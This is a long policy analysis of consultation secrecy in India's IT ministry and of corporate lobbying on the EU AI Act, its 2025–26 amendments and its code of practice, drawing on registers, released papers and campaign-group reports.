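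None of these cases was about a consultation, so a future court could distinguish them. In the Supreme Court of India's *HDFC Bank Ltd. & Ors. Versus Union of India & Ors* (2022), two judges let banks challenge disclosure orders that relied on the 2015 ruling. They said, without giving a final opinion, that the earlier judges had not balanced the right to information against privacy. They were concerned about bank customers' data and did not question the definition of a fiduciary. As the law stands, MeitY's reading looks weak, but an applicant might need years of appeals to prove it.

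### Requests that officials refused

MeitY has used clause (e) to withhold AI documents before, though not in a consultation on a law. In January 2024 it invited proposals for tools and frameworks for responsible AI and said it would fund at least ten research projects. MediaNama (2024) asked for copies of the proposals and a list of the organisations that had received grants. The ministry refused the copies under clause (e) and said it had no information on the recipients.

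Applicants for research money compete with each other, and their unpublished plans may deserve protection, which clause (d) exists to provide. By choosing clause (e) instead, the ministry avoided having to show that release would harm any applicant. A year later it made the same choice for the data protection rules, where the case for some secrecy was weaker.

The telecom department refused a request that did concern a draft law. In 2025 it proposed to extend its cybersecurity rules beyond telecom companies to businesses that identify their users by phone number, which could include anything from WhatsApp to a shop that texts receipts. These businesses would have to check numbers through a government platform. Speakers at a discussion organised by MediaNama (2025) said each check would cost 1.5 or 3 rupees, at least ten times the 0.12 to 0.15 rupees for a code sent by text message.

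When MediaNama asked for the comments on the proposal, the department withheld them under two law enforcement exemptions, one protecting people who give information in confidence and the other protecting investigations. Maansi Verma, founder of the civic group Maadhyam, told MediaNama that neither seemed to apply on a literal reading. The department had released the comments on the original version of the same telecom security rules, almost a year after MediaNama requested them. Any risk of exposing an informant would have applied to those comments too.

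Verma suggested a more ordinary explanation, that some departments hold comments back until the rules are final, but the telecom regulator publishes them during its consultations. A delay would be easier to defend than a permanent refusal, but the department did not give that as its reason. According to MediaNama, the government has also refused to release submissions on an earlier data protection bill, online gaming policy and a broadcasting bill.

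### The case for secrecy, premise by premise

In its notice, MeitY says it keeps submissions secret so that people can comment freely. The argument is that frank comments are valuable, that people would be less frank if the public could read them, and that this loss would outweigh the public's gain from reading them. Because the ministry withholds everything, it must also assume that partial secrecy would not work.

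The value of a frank comment depends on what it contains. An engineer who explains why a consent system fails for users with old phones is telling officials something they may not know. A company that wants a lighter legal duty has good reason to ask for it even if others can read its comments, so secrecy adds little to such requests.

The claim that publication deters frankness is harder to test, but the ministry has provided some evidence. In 2018 it drafted new rules for intermediaries, the platforms and service providers that carry other people's content. It later released the responses, with the senders' names attached, in MeitY's 608-page *Public Comments On Draft Intermediary Guidelines Rules, 2018*. The opening pages include frank criticism. Three professors from Bangalore proposed a tribunal that could fine officials for wrongful demands for users' data. A Mumbai branch of the All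 India Professionals Congress, part of the main opposition party, told the government that one of its rules violated free speech. Wipro, one of India's largest IT companies, called the definition of the authorities that could order takedowns "too vague and broad".

The published letters are good evidence that some people will criticise the government under their own names. They are weaker evidence about everyone else, because a compilation can't include letters that people decided not to send, and the senders may not have known that the ministry would publish theirs. Groups such as Access Now and Hunton's policy centre chose to publicise their own comments, but public advocacy is part of their work. In Britain, the copyright consultation drew 11,520 responses after officials had warned that names might become public. That counts against the idea that few people will respond if their submissions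 may be published, though it does not show that the responses were frank.

A fairer test would compare what the same kinds of company told the same ministry with and without a promise of secrecy. MeitY could do this with its files from 2018 and 2025, but outsiders can't because they don't have access to the submissions made under that promise.

Secrecy can also make comments less accurate. A company has a reason to get its cost estimate right if it expects rivals and critics to read it, and it can exaggerate more safely if only officials will. Confidentiality may therefore bring the ministry franker comments from some senders and less accurate ones from others, and the ministry has published nothing to show which effect is larger.

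Letting the public read the submissions also helps the ministry, because outsiders can correct errors in them as well as check the ministry's summary.

The argument for blanket confidentiality is weakest in assuming that only full secrecy will do. Officials can leave out the name of an individual who asks for anonymity, and black out a contract price. If they fear that senders will be pressured while a rule is still open, they can publish once it is final, although corrections would then come too late. The 2018 compilation shows that careless publication can hurt people, since the ministry left in email addresses and mobile phone numbers, but officials can delete such details before publishing. The case for secrecy therefore justifies protecting some people and some passages, but not withholding 6,915 submissions regardless of their content.

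### The critic and the company

Blanket confidentiality covers everyone who sends a submission, but it helps some more than others. One sender might be a small critic of the state, such as a lawyer who objects to the government's powers under the data protection rules. One draft rule let the government demand personal data from companies and stop them from telling the person concerned. The Supreme Court lawyer Vrinda Bhandari told Outlook India that the rule was "extremely broad" and lacked safeguards.

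Keeping a lawyer's name from the public helps if she fears online abuse or an angry client, but not if she fears the government, because the ministry still knows who she is. She would be safer if she could comment without identifying herself, since confidentiality requires her to trust the institution she is criticising.

A large company, by contrast, usually has staff to deal with the ministry, and the ministry already knows its views. Clause (d) covers its trade secrets. It gains from blanket confidentiality because customers, rivals, journalists and its own employees can't see what it asked for, so it can support strong privacy rules in its advertising while opposing them in its submission.

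Companies have one better reason to want secrecy. A foreign platform that depends on the Indian government's goodwill might tell officials privately that a rule is unworkable, but not want to embarrass them in public. Some useful warnings probably reach ministries this way. Wipro, a big company, published blunt criticism of the 2018 draft, but it is Indian and the rules were aimed mostly at other companies. Officials could address this concern by delaying publication, or by withholding particular passages for stated reasons.

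### The 2014 policy and the current position

Since 2014, the government's Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy has directed ministries to publish draft laws and rules, normally for at least 30 days, and to post a summary of the comments on their websites. It does not require them to publish the comments themselves. MeitY's plan to keep submissions on the data protection rules secret and then publish a summary without names was therefore compatible with the policy, provided that the summary appeared.

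The policy is also not binding. Verma told MediaNama that nobody can use it to compel a ministry to release comments or even a summary. An access request may not help either, because the Supreme Court has held that the Right to Information Act does not oblige an authority to compile information it doesn't have. A citizen therefore can't use the Act to make MeitY write a summary.

The policy covers draft laws and rules, so it should apply to the synthetic-content rules. It is harder to apply to the AI governance report, which led to voluntary guidelines, or to a working paper. The Internet Freedom Foundation nevertheless invoked the policy for the governance report, and argued that it also calls for consultation in several languages and for offline methods such as public hearings.

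Parliament's standing committees, which examine bills and policy by subject, use language similar to the ministry's. According to Verma, they say they will hold comments in a fiduciary capacity or keep them confidential, but they usually make them public when they report. MeitY adopted the committees' wording but not their practice of publishing the comments later. The committees also have a stronger legal basis for secrecy than a ministry, because the Act separately exempts information whose release would breach parliamentary privilege.

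The law has meanwhile moved towards secrecy. The Act's exemption for personal information used to let officials release it if a larger public interest justified doing so. An amendment removing this condition took effect in November 2025, when the government brought the data protection rules into force, as SFLC.in's *Implications of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 on Press Freedom* explains. Section 8(2) still allows release in the public interest, but the exemption itself no longer requires officials to consider it. The transparency activist Venkatesh Nayak challenged the change in the Supreme Court in February 2026, according to Sharma's *The Data Protection Act Is Critical For Privacy* (2026).

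In consultations, the amendment makes it easier to withhold the names of individuals, including the lobbyist who signs a company's letter. It should not protect the company's name, as Verma pointed out, or its arguments, but officials may still try to withhold them. Mohan (2026) reports in *Indians demand more info than ever and govt finds new ways to say no* that Indians filed a record number of information requests in 2024–25, that the government is answering fewer of them, and that ministries often cite personal data or national security when they refuse.

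## What lobbying records show about the EU AI Act

India's IT ministry kept the comments on its data protection rules confidential. Lobbying on the EU AI Act is easier to follow because the EU routinely publishes some information about lobbyists, and access requests have revealed more. Campaign groups that want tighter limits on corporate lobbying have collected most of this information.

### Registers, meeting lists and released papers

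The EU's lobby register lists organisations that try to influence EU institutions. Registration isn't legally required, but unregistered lobbyists can't get a pass to the Parliament building or a meeting with a commissioner. Each company or trade association declares its lobbyists, the legislation it tracks and a range for its yearly lobbying costs, with no breakdown by law. The register can therefore show that a company has a large lobbying budget and an interest in the AI Act, but not how much it spent lobbying on the Act.

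It is also hard to compare companies' lobbying spending with that of their critics. Since September 2021, organisations that class themselves as non-commercial, such as charities, have declared their whole budget and main funders instead of their lobbying costs (LobbyControl, *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League*, 2026). LobbyControl is a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules.

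Commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of the Commission's departments have had to publish details of their meetings with lobbyists since late 2014. Lower-ranking officials, who do much of the drafting, had no such duty while the EU was negotiating the Act. Until autumn 2023, Parliament required publication only from members in leading roles on a law, such as the rapporteurs who prepare its position. An entry usually gives only a date, a name and a few words on the subject, so it is good evidence that a meeting took place but weak evidence of what anyone asked for.

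Papers, emails and minutes that officials release on request come closest to showing what a company wanted, and sometimes include its own proposed wording. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates and opposes corporate lobbying, has collected many of the papers released by the Commission and national governments. The released records are patchy, and the group's *Byte by byte* points out that access requests don't reach the meetings of individual members of Parliament.

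### Adding up the ranges

The most widely quoted figure for tech lobbying in the EU is €151 million a year. The same two groups calculated it from the register in October 2025, after calculating €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). A news report, *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, describes their method as conservative. They count each organisation's spending as the lowest value in its range, or as €5,000 if it is in the bottom range.

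Suppose that Quillmere, the invented AI developer, declares between €500,000 and €599,999, its trade association between €100,000 and €199,999, and a start-up less than €10,000. The groups would add €500,000, €100,000 and €5,000 to get €605,000, but the three could have spent almost €810,000, about a third more. The groups could also count some money twice, if Quillmere includes its membership fee in its own costs and the association spends the fee on lobbying.

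Wrong entries can matter more than the ranges. In 2025 the groups reported suspected errors across all industries to the register's staff, which led to corrections worth €47.7 million. About 95 percent of that amount came from lowered figures and deleted entries, and only €2.45 million came from organisations that raised their figures. LobbyControl still thinks that companies spend more than they declare, and gives examples of firms whose budgets look too small for the staff they list.

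The growth since 2021 is more reliable than any single total because the groups have used much the same source and approach each time, although part of the growth is inflation. Much of the money comes from a few organisations. The ten biggest spenders declared €49 million, up from €40 million two years earlier, and Amazon alone added €4.2 million, according to Euronews. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the number of full-time lobbyists working on tech policy rose from 699 to 890 over the same period.

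*Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) reports that large tech companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025. AI was the most common subject, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). The Act was already law by then, so these meetings could have influenced how the Commission applied it or whether the Commission reopened it, but not how the EU wrote it.

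### The expert group and the first proposal

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethical guidelines, which came out in April 2019. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, counts 37 of the group's 56 experts as representatives of the tech industry. It also reports that nine of the academic and civil society members had funding ties to large tech companies. The figure of 37 looks high. The Commission appointed 52 people, and the companies among them included an insurer and a drugmaker, so SOMO must be using a wide definition of "tech industry". The digital-rights group Access Now, which had a seat, also complained that industry dominated.

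In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper with options for a law. The white paper received 1,215 responses, according to the explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Companies and business associations sent 352 of them, or 29 percent, individuals sent 406, and civil society groups sent 160. The proposal itself drew about 300 more comments, which anyone can read on the Have Your Say portal.

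Companies also talked to officials in private while the Commission drafted the proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* says companies lobbied to assess high-risk systems themselves, and the 2021 proposal allowed this for most such systems. SOMO also says the Commission's decision to regulate AI like a product, with standards bodies filling in the details, came from the expert group. Both choices suited the industry, but the EU has regulated toys, machinery and many other goods this way since the 1980s, so officials could have chosen the same model without prompting.

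### Who answers for a general-purpose model

The 2021 proposal put the heaviest duties on AI systems with a risky purpose, such as sorting job applications. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, so it was unclear who would be responsible if a customer used it for something risky. If a hospital sorts patient referrals with a tool that runs on Quillmere's model, the law could put the duties on Quillmere, on the company that built the tool, or on both.

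At a meeting in March 2023, Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate risky applications instead of the technology itself, according to the minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that OpenAI had already made the same case to the EU shortly before it released ChatGPT in late 2022. A developer can't foresee every use its customers will find for a model, and most of those uses will be harmless. But a company that builds a tool on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or repair the model, and a flaw in the model may carry over to every tool that runs on it.

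In late 2022 the Council agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the details to the Commission. The following March, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT, which produce complex text without human oversight, as high-risk. Members reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most in any month of 2023 that the group counted. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven of them, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

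By June, Parliament had replaced the March proposal with separate, lighter duties for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying appears to have succeeded. The timing is consistent with that, but some members had their own objections. Axel Voss, a German conservative, argued that the March proposal would label many harmless activities high-risk. Parliament's compromise also created duties that the Commission had never proposed, and the companies spent the rest of the year trying to weaken them.

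### The negotiations of 2023

After Parliament voted in June, it negotiated the final text with the Council and the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held with outsiders in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of these (87 percent). Google had 10. Civil society groups had 12 and academics had one. Members of Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI, of which 185 (67 percent) were with companies and trade associations. Industry's share of members' meetings had been 56 percent between 2019 and 2022.

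The Parliament figures come from a database that collected members' entries on 12 October 2023, so they miss the last two months of negotiation. The database includes any meeting whose title or related file mentioned AI, whether or not anyone discussed the Act, and it leaves some lobbyists unclassified. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before the June vote, so the figures are more informative about Parliament's position than about the trilogues.

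Businesses sent 29 percent of the responses to the white paper but had 87 percent of the meetings with senior Commission officials in 2023. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a company normally responds to a consultation once but can meet officials many times. Repeated meetings are also part of the advantage, because they let a company answer objections and react to new drafts.

The Swedish government released papers that companies had sent to member states during the trilogues. Meta's was 134 pages long and copied the negotiators' layout, with columns for the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. In the fourth column, where the negotiators would put their compromise, Meta put its own wording for dozens of articles and gave its reasons.

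In a paper of 13 October, Microsoft asked member states to focus on "the most capable category of models". Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the timing as a clear sign that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the negotiations. It may have, but Google had asked in early September for rules on "only the most capable foundation models", so the idea was already circulating.

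The group published its analysis before negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The table compares the companies' requests with the Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

| What companies asked member states for | What the 2024 Act requires |
| --- | --- |
| Remove references to independent experts (Microsoft) | Developers of the most capable models must test them, but need not use outside testers |
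| Exempt models that are not on the market (Microsoft) | Exempts models in research and development before release |
| Reject the tier for advanced models (Google) | Has such a tier, with extra duties |
| Limit transparency duties to images, audio and video (Microsoft) or to deepfakes (Google) | People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and this includes text chatbots |
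| Remove the duty to disclose copyright training material (Google, Microsoft, Meta) | Developers must publish a summary of their training content |
| Replace "environmental impact" with "energy efficiency" (Microsoft) | Developers must document the energy a model consumes |

The companies got much of what they wanted on outside checks but little on copyright and chatbots. Where they succeeded, others had asked for the same things. The US government suggested in August 2023 that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. France, which hoped that its start-up Mistral would produce a European rival to ChatGPT, opposed strict duties on foundation models, and Germany and Italy joined it. The papers don't show how much of the outcome was due to Microsoft rather than the US or French government.

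### In public and in private

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI models. The same month he said in Europe that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, and then withdrew the threat. The company was milder in private. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had assured her it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and had asked for "flexibility".

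Google's case is closer to what critics expect. In public, the company said it would keep working with the EU to understand its concerns, and its chief executive and a commissioner announced a voluntary pact on AI. But in its papers to member states, Google asked them to delete the copyright duty and reject the top tier.

Google's public support for regulation in general was consistent with its private opposition to particular duties. But someone who followed only the public statements would not have known which duties Google wanted to remove, and could not have responded to its reasons.

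### The Digital Omnibus

In October 2025, Euronews reported that the Commission was not considering a pause in applying the AI Act. Three weeks later, the Commission proposed postponing part of the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which also covered data protection and cookies. It had published a call for evidence that autumn and held "reality checks", sessions on how rules work in practice. LobbyControl counted 138 attendees at five of these sessions, including 114 companies and nine civil society organisations. These figures cover the whole package, so they don't show who came to discuss AI.

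*how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the proposal with industry papers. According to The Good Lobby's summary, seven of the eight major changes matched. Three of the changes concern the AI Act.

Under the Act, a company can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a high-risk category, but it must then register the system in a public database. The Commission proposed to drop this duty. Dot Europe, a trade association, had asked for this change, and DigitalEurope, another trade association, wanted to abolish the databases.

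The Commission also proposed delaying the high-risk rules by nearly a year and a half at most. DigitalEurope had asked for a delay of at least 12 months after the relevant technical standards came out, and Meta had asked the EU to pause the whole Act. Finally, the Commission wanted to let more companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Google had asked for this permission to cover all AI systems and general-purpose models.

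Most of these requests were in responses to the call for evidence, which anyone can read on the Commission's portal. Researchers needed the Swedish government's cooperation to get comparable papers for the 2023 negotiations. The formal consultation therefore made the lobbying easier to verify, although the reality checks did not.

The matches are suggestive, but the groups looked for requests the Commission had met and did not count those it had refused. DigitalEurope and Meta both asked for more than they got. The delay also happened because the standards companies would use to comply were late.

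The comparison also covers only the November 2025 proposal, which Parliament and the Council then changed. The final regulation, dated 8 July 2026, moves the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, extends the permission to process personal data for some bias checks and gives the AI Office more enforcement powers, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also adds prohibited uses of AI, which the groups' quoted requests do not include. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, considers in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the amendments keep the Act's basic approach and mainly adjust deadlines and supervisors' powers.

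Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the regulation's full title, which shows that the regulation also amends the EU's 2023 law on machinery. The Commission's proposal did not amend that law. To find out who wanted the change, researchers would need the papers and meeting records from the first half of 2026, including those of national governments.

The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, criticised the Commission for proposing the digital packages without a comprehensive assessment of their effects. It called the estimates of savings for business "overly simplistic and one-sided". Without a full assessment, outsiders had less evidence to compare with the companies' own figures.

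### The Ombudsman's finding on other fast-tracked laws

Six days after the Commission proposed the AI amendments, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in the way the Commission had prepared other laws in a hurry. The *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) covers proposals on large companies' duties to check their supply chains, on farm policy and on migrant smuggling, but not the AI Act.

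The Commission's rules on impact assessments and public consultations allow exceptions for "political urgency" but don't define it. The Commission argued that the rules are not legally binding and that it had good reasons to hurry, such as weak competitiveness and farmers' protests, some of which had turned violent. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission must sometimes act fast. But she held that an institution that publishes rules for itself limits its own discretion and must give reasons when it departs from them.

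Her staff found few recorded reasons for skipping the usual steps. For the supply-chain proposal, the Commission produced an email that gave instructions without explaining them, and for the other two it had no written decision to skip the steps. Its departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the supply-chain proposal. On farm policy, it consulted only the four main farming organisations and published its supporting evidence seven months after the changes became law.

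The supply-chain case is the closest to the AI amendments. In both, the Commission relied on a reality check, most of the guests came from industry, and the Commission could not explain how it had chosen them. The process for the AI amendments was better in one respect, because their call for evidence was about the digital package itself, while the one cited for the supply-chain law was about reporting duties in general.

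In February 2026 the Commission promised to record and explain future exceptions to its Better Regulation rules, to consider clearer criteria for urgency and to publish its evidence within three months of a proposal. In April it listed criteria, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) calls this too vague. The Ombudsman also noted that the promise to record exceptions seemed to cover only requests from departments, whereas in her three cases the request had come from the Commission's leadership. The Commission had also removed a summary of stakeholders' views from the required contents of its evidence papers.

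She closed the cases in June without deciding whether the promises were enough, and will judge them by later complaints. The three-month limit could be too long for laws that move as fast as the AI amendments. Evidence that arrived at the deadline would have missed more than a third of that debate.

### Closed files and partisan compilers

The largest gap in the record concerns national governments. Vidal (2025) and a colleague spent more than a year asking seven European governments for records of their meetings with large tech companies about AI. Spain's economy ministry refused to release any minutes, saying they were internal notes. Denmark's digital ministry confirmed it had met companies but said nobody had taken minutes. Germany's chancellery and a British department objected to the work or cost involved, and Ireland blacked out passages to protect companies' commercial interests.

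Spain's refusal to release its papers matters most for the Act, because Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the member states in the trilogues. Sweden released its papers, so the public knows what Google and Microsoft sent to the Swedish government but much less about what they told the Spanish government.

The campaign groups' counts come from public entries, so anyone can check them. Their interpretations need more care. For example, ClientEarth's *Ombudswoman keeps heat on Commission over fast-tracked rollback agenda* (2026) attributes to the Ombudsman the view that reality checks are structurally imbalanced. In her decision, the complainants make that argument, and she says only that it is unclear whether the sessions allow balanced representation.

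Companies and the organisations they fund describe this kind of contact as ordinary and useful. The consultancy Oxera, which wrote reports for Amazon on an earlier digital law, told SOMO that its work was "evidence-based analysis that informs policy debates". The Connected Commerce Council, which Google backs, said it helps small businesses engage with policymakers. Officials need information from companies, and Meta's 134 pages probably saved some of them time. But rights groups have far less money and staff for this work, so an official who wanted ready-made wording for dozens of articles was more likely to have Meta's than theirs.

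## Closed drafting groups for the EU's code of practice and standards

The papers that companies sent during the negotiations were mostly about the AI Act's articles, but the articles leave many details undecided. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If the system sorts job applications, someone has to decide how to measure its accuracy, on whose applications, and how many errors are too many. The duties for general-purpose models are just as broad. Developers of the most capable models must "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks their models create, but the articles don't list those risks.

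Technical standards will spell out the duties for high-risk systems, and the code of practice does the same for general-purpose models. People outside the EU institutions write both texts, so a company that wants lighter duties has good reason to lobby them.

Regulators will presume that an AI system built to a standard meets the requirements the standard covers, as the European Commission explained in its request for the AI standards. This "presumption of conformity" applies only once the Commission has checked the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company can in theory prove compliance some other way, but the standard can be the only way in practice, according to the European Ombudsman's letter of September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The letter adds that the AI standards will involve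 "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical choices.

### Writing the code

*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, points out that EU legislation has no general procedure for drawing up a code of practice. The Commission therefore had wide discretion. Its AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, which concern every general-purpose model, and the other three covered the most capable models. The experts wrote the text, and about 1,000 participants could give feedback in workshops and plenary sessions, according to Euronews.

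The chairs published a first draft in November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The final code followed on 10 July. Anyone could read the drafts, whereas the negotiators of the Act had not published their working texts. Participants could also comment in writing, although they had less than three weeks for the third draft. The chairs collected these comments through a survey, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

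Most participants could not follow the discussions between the chairs and the developers. The Internet of Things' *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the AI Office held a separate workshop for companies that make general-purpose models before the first draft came out. It later held more. The most detailed account is *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published with LobbyControl in April 2025. It reports that 15 of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. The roughly 350 other organisations could not attend. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the other participants never received minutes of these workshops, despite a commitment to share them.

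Participants did not get a full list of who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for one without success. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked people up afterwards to find possible allies.

The AI Office hired consultants to help run the drafting process despite their ties to developers, and *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports a planned complaint about those ties. In the large online meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance through a polling tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though insiders said officials sometimes sidestepped the controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights group, said participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, and could only react with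 emojis. Voting favours questions that many people share, so a specialist with a narrow technical objection had little chance of raising it.

Deadlines made participation harder for small organisations. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot on a document before they had seen it, and the third draft arrived nearly a month late without warning. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop and got one after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them.

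Some of this account comes from anonymous insiders, and the AI Office had not answered the group's questions when the report came out. Torchio and Goodger are less critical and think the Commission mostly managed the drafting skilfully, but they also report that experts in the working groups saw a clear loss of transparency around the time of the third draft. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Torchio and Goodger thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, and Corporate Europe Observatory quotes people from both organisations. *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), by the European Writers' Council, endorses the criticism from a participant's point of view. But in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), BEUC, a consumer organisation that had contributed since September 2024, welcomed the openness it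 had found.

### What happened to the discrimination clause

The drafts are public, so outsiders can follow a clause from one draft to the next. The clause on discrimination mattered because it was in the list of systemic risks, which determined what developers of the most capable models had to test for and reduce.

The first draft listed discrimination as one of six systemic risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, thought the wording too narrow because it covered only "large-scale" and "illegal" discrimination. CDT (2024) argued that requiring scale could give small minorities lower priority, although the right to non-discrimination is meant to protect minorities. It also argued that "illegal" was a poor test because it was not yet clear exactly how discrimination law applies to these models.

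The second draft split the list into "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, which companies had to assess, and "additional risks for consideration", which were optional. Most threats to fundamental rights went on the optional list, but large-scale illegal discrimination stayed on the compulsory one, as Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* shows. Torchio and Goodger describe discrimination as optional from this draft onwards, but they seem to have the date wrong. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that they had tried to find compromises between developers, civil society and others, and that the text would need plenty of changes.

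Google and Microsoft then sent papers to member states, whose representatives on the EU's AI Board would have to approve the code. Both companies argued in identical words that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move to the optional list. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw the papers, concludes that the two competitors coordinated their positions. That is the most likely explanation, although both could have copied the wording from a trade association.

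The third draft moved the discrimination clause to the optional list, now called "other types of risk for potential consideration". A developer had to assess discrimination only if the developer could reasonably foresee the risk and it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The legal argument for the change rested on the Act's definition of a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A small, old model can also sort job applications unfairly, so on a strict reading of "specific", discrimination doesn't qualify. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this a narrow interpretation and points out that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks. The definition also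 supports CDT because it counts a model's reach and its effects on fundamental rights, and a bias matters more in a model that thousands of companies build on. The preamble makes CDT's reading the stronger one, but the companies' reading was not absurd.

In a joint letter from civil society participants, CDT (2025) and others warned that the move would lead outside assessors to look only at the risks a developer had selected. Developers could also refuse to give European companies information about the other risks. Suppose Quillmere, the invented AI developer, decided that its model posed no foreseeable risk of discrimination. A company that used the model to sort patient referrals for a hospital could then ask Quillmere for its bias tests and learn that there were none.

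Hugging Face, a developer that hosts openly available models and was invited to the separate workshops, also objected to the new list. In its *EU AI Act*, it repeated the objections it had raised to the compulsory risks since the first draft. It wanted developers to concentrate on "risks that present more immediate concerns".

The final code no longer calls any risk optional, which Torchio and Goodger welcome as the end of the hierarchy, but some of the hierarchy remains. Every signatory with a model in the top class must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination instead falls under fundamental rights, one of several broad types of risk that a developer must consider when identifying what other risks its model might pose. The developer decides whether the risk counts as systemic.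 Torchio and Goodger ask the AI Office to add discrimination to the code's list when it reviews the text, which they expect by 2027.

Google and Microsoft got most of what they had asked for, although the final wording is better for their critics than the third draft. Their papers may not have caused the change. The chairs may have accepted the legal argument on its merits, and other participants may have made it in written comments. But the papers were confidential, so the rights groups that opposed the change had little chance to answer them.

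Other parts of the code also became weaker. The second draft committed developers to "copyright due diligence" when they acquired datasets from others, while the third committed them only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The final text dropped the protection for whistleblowers. Torchio and Goodger think the Commission made significant concessions, especially in the last few months, when participants say it also became less open. The final code still includes outside evaluation of models, which the companies had resisted, but it exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

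### Were the developers outnumbered?

At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the developers. It was right about the numbers, since of the nearly 400 organisations the AI Office had approved, a little over 30 were companies on the list for the separate workshops. But the developers spent far more time with the people writing the code.

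The Commission had good reasons to talk to developers separately. The code is voluntary, so it protects nobody if the developers don't sign it. Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google was wavering. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the developers' signatures the code would be "a joke". The chairs also needed to know how developers test their models and which measures they could carry out, which is hard to learn in a plenary with hundreds of muted participants. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, called the arrangement a compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all.

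By September 2025 most large Western developers had signed the code of practice or said they would, and among the largest only Meta had refused. By that measure, the separate workshops worked, or at least did no harm.

None of this explains why the other participants couldn't read the minutes. A company is unlikely to reveal trade secrets in front of thirty competitors, so most of what it said in the meetings should have been fit for a rights group to read. Officials could have removed anything dangerous, such as details of an unfixed security flaw. A company's threat not to sign also gives it bargaining power, so others have reason to want to know what it asked for.

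Like the workshops, direct approaches to governments and the Commission bypassed the working groups. Google and Microsoft sent their papers to national governments, and the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code. None of this lobbying was visible in the working groups or plenaries.

### The committee that writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC, which are developing the standards for the AI Act, are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Ireland's NSAI. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission asked them for standards in May 2023, a year before the EU adopted the Act, and sent a revised request in 2025.

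The national bodies appoint experts, who draft the standards in working groups. The national bodies open the finished draft to comments from anyone, a stage called the public enquiry, and then vote on it. Next, the Commission checks the text and decides whether to publish the reference that gives companies the presumption of conformity. Parliament and the member states can still object after that.

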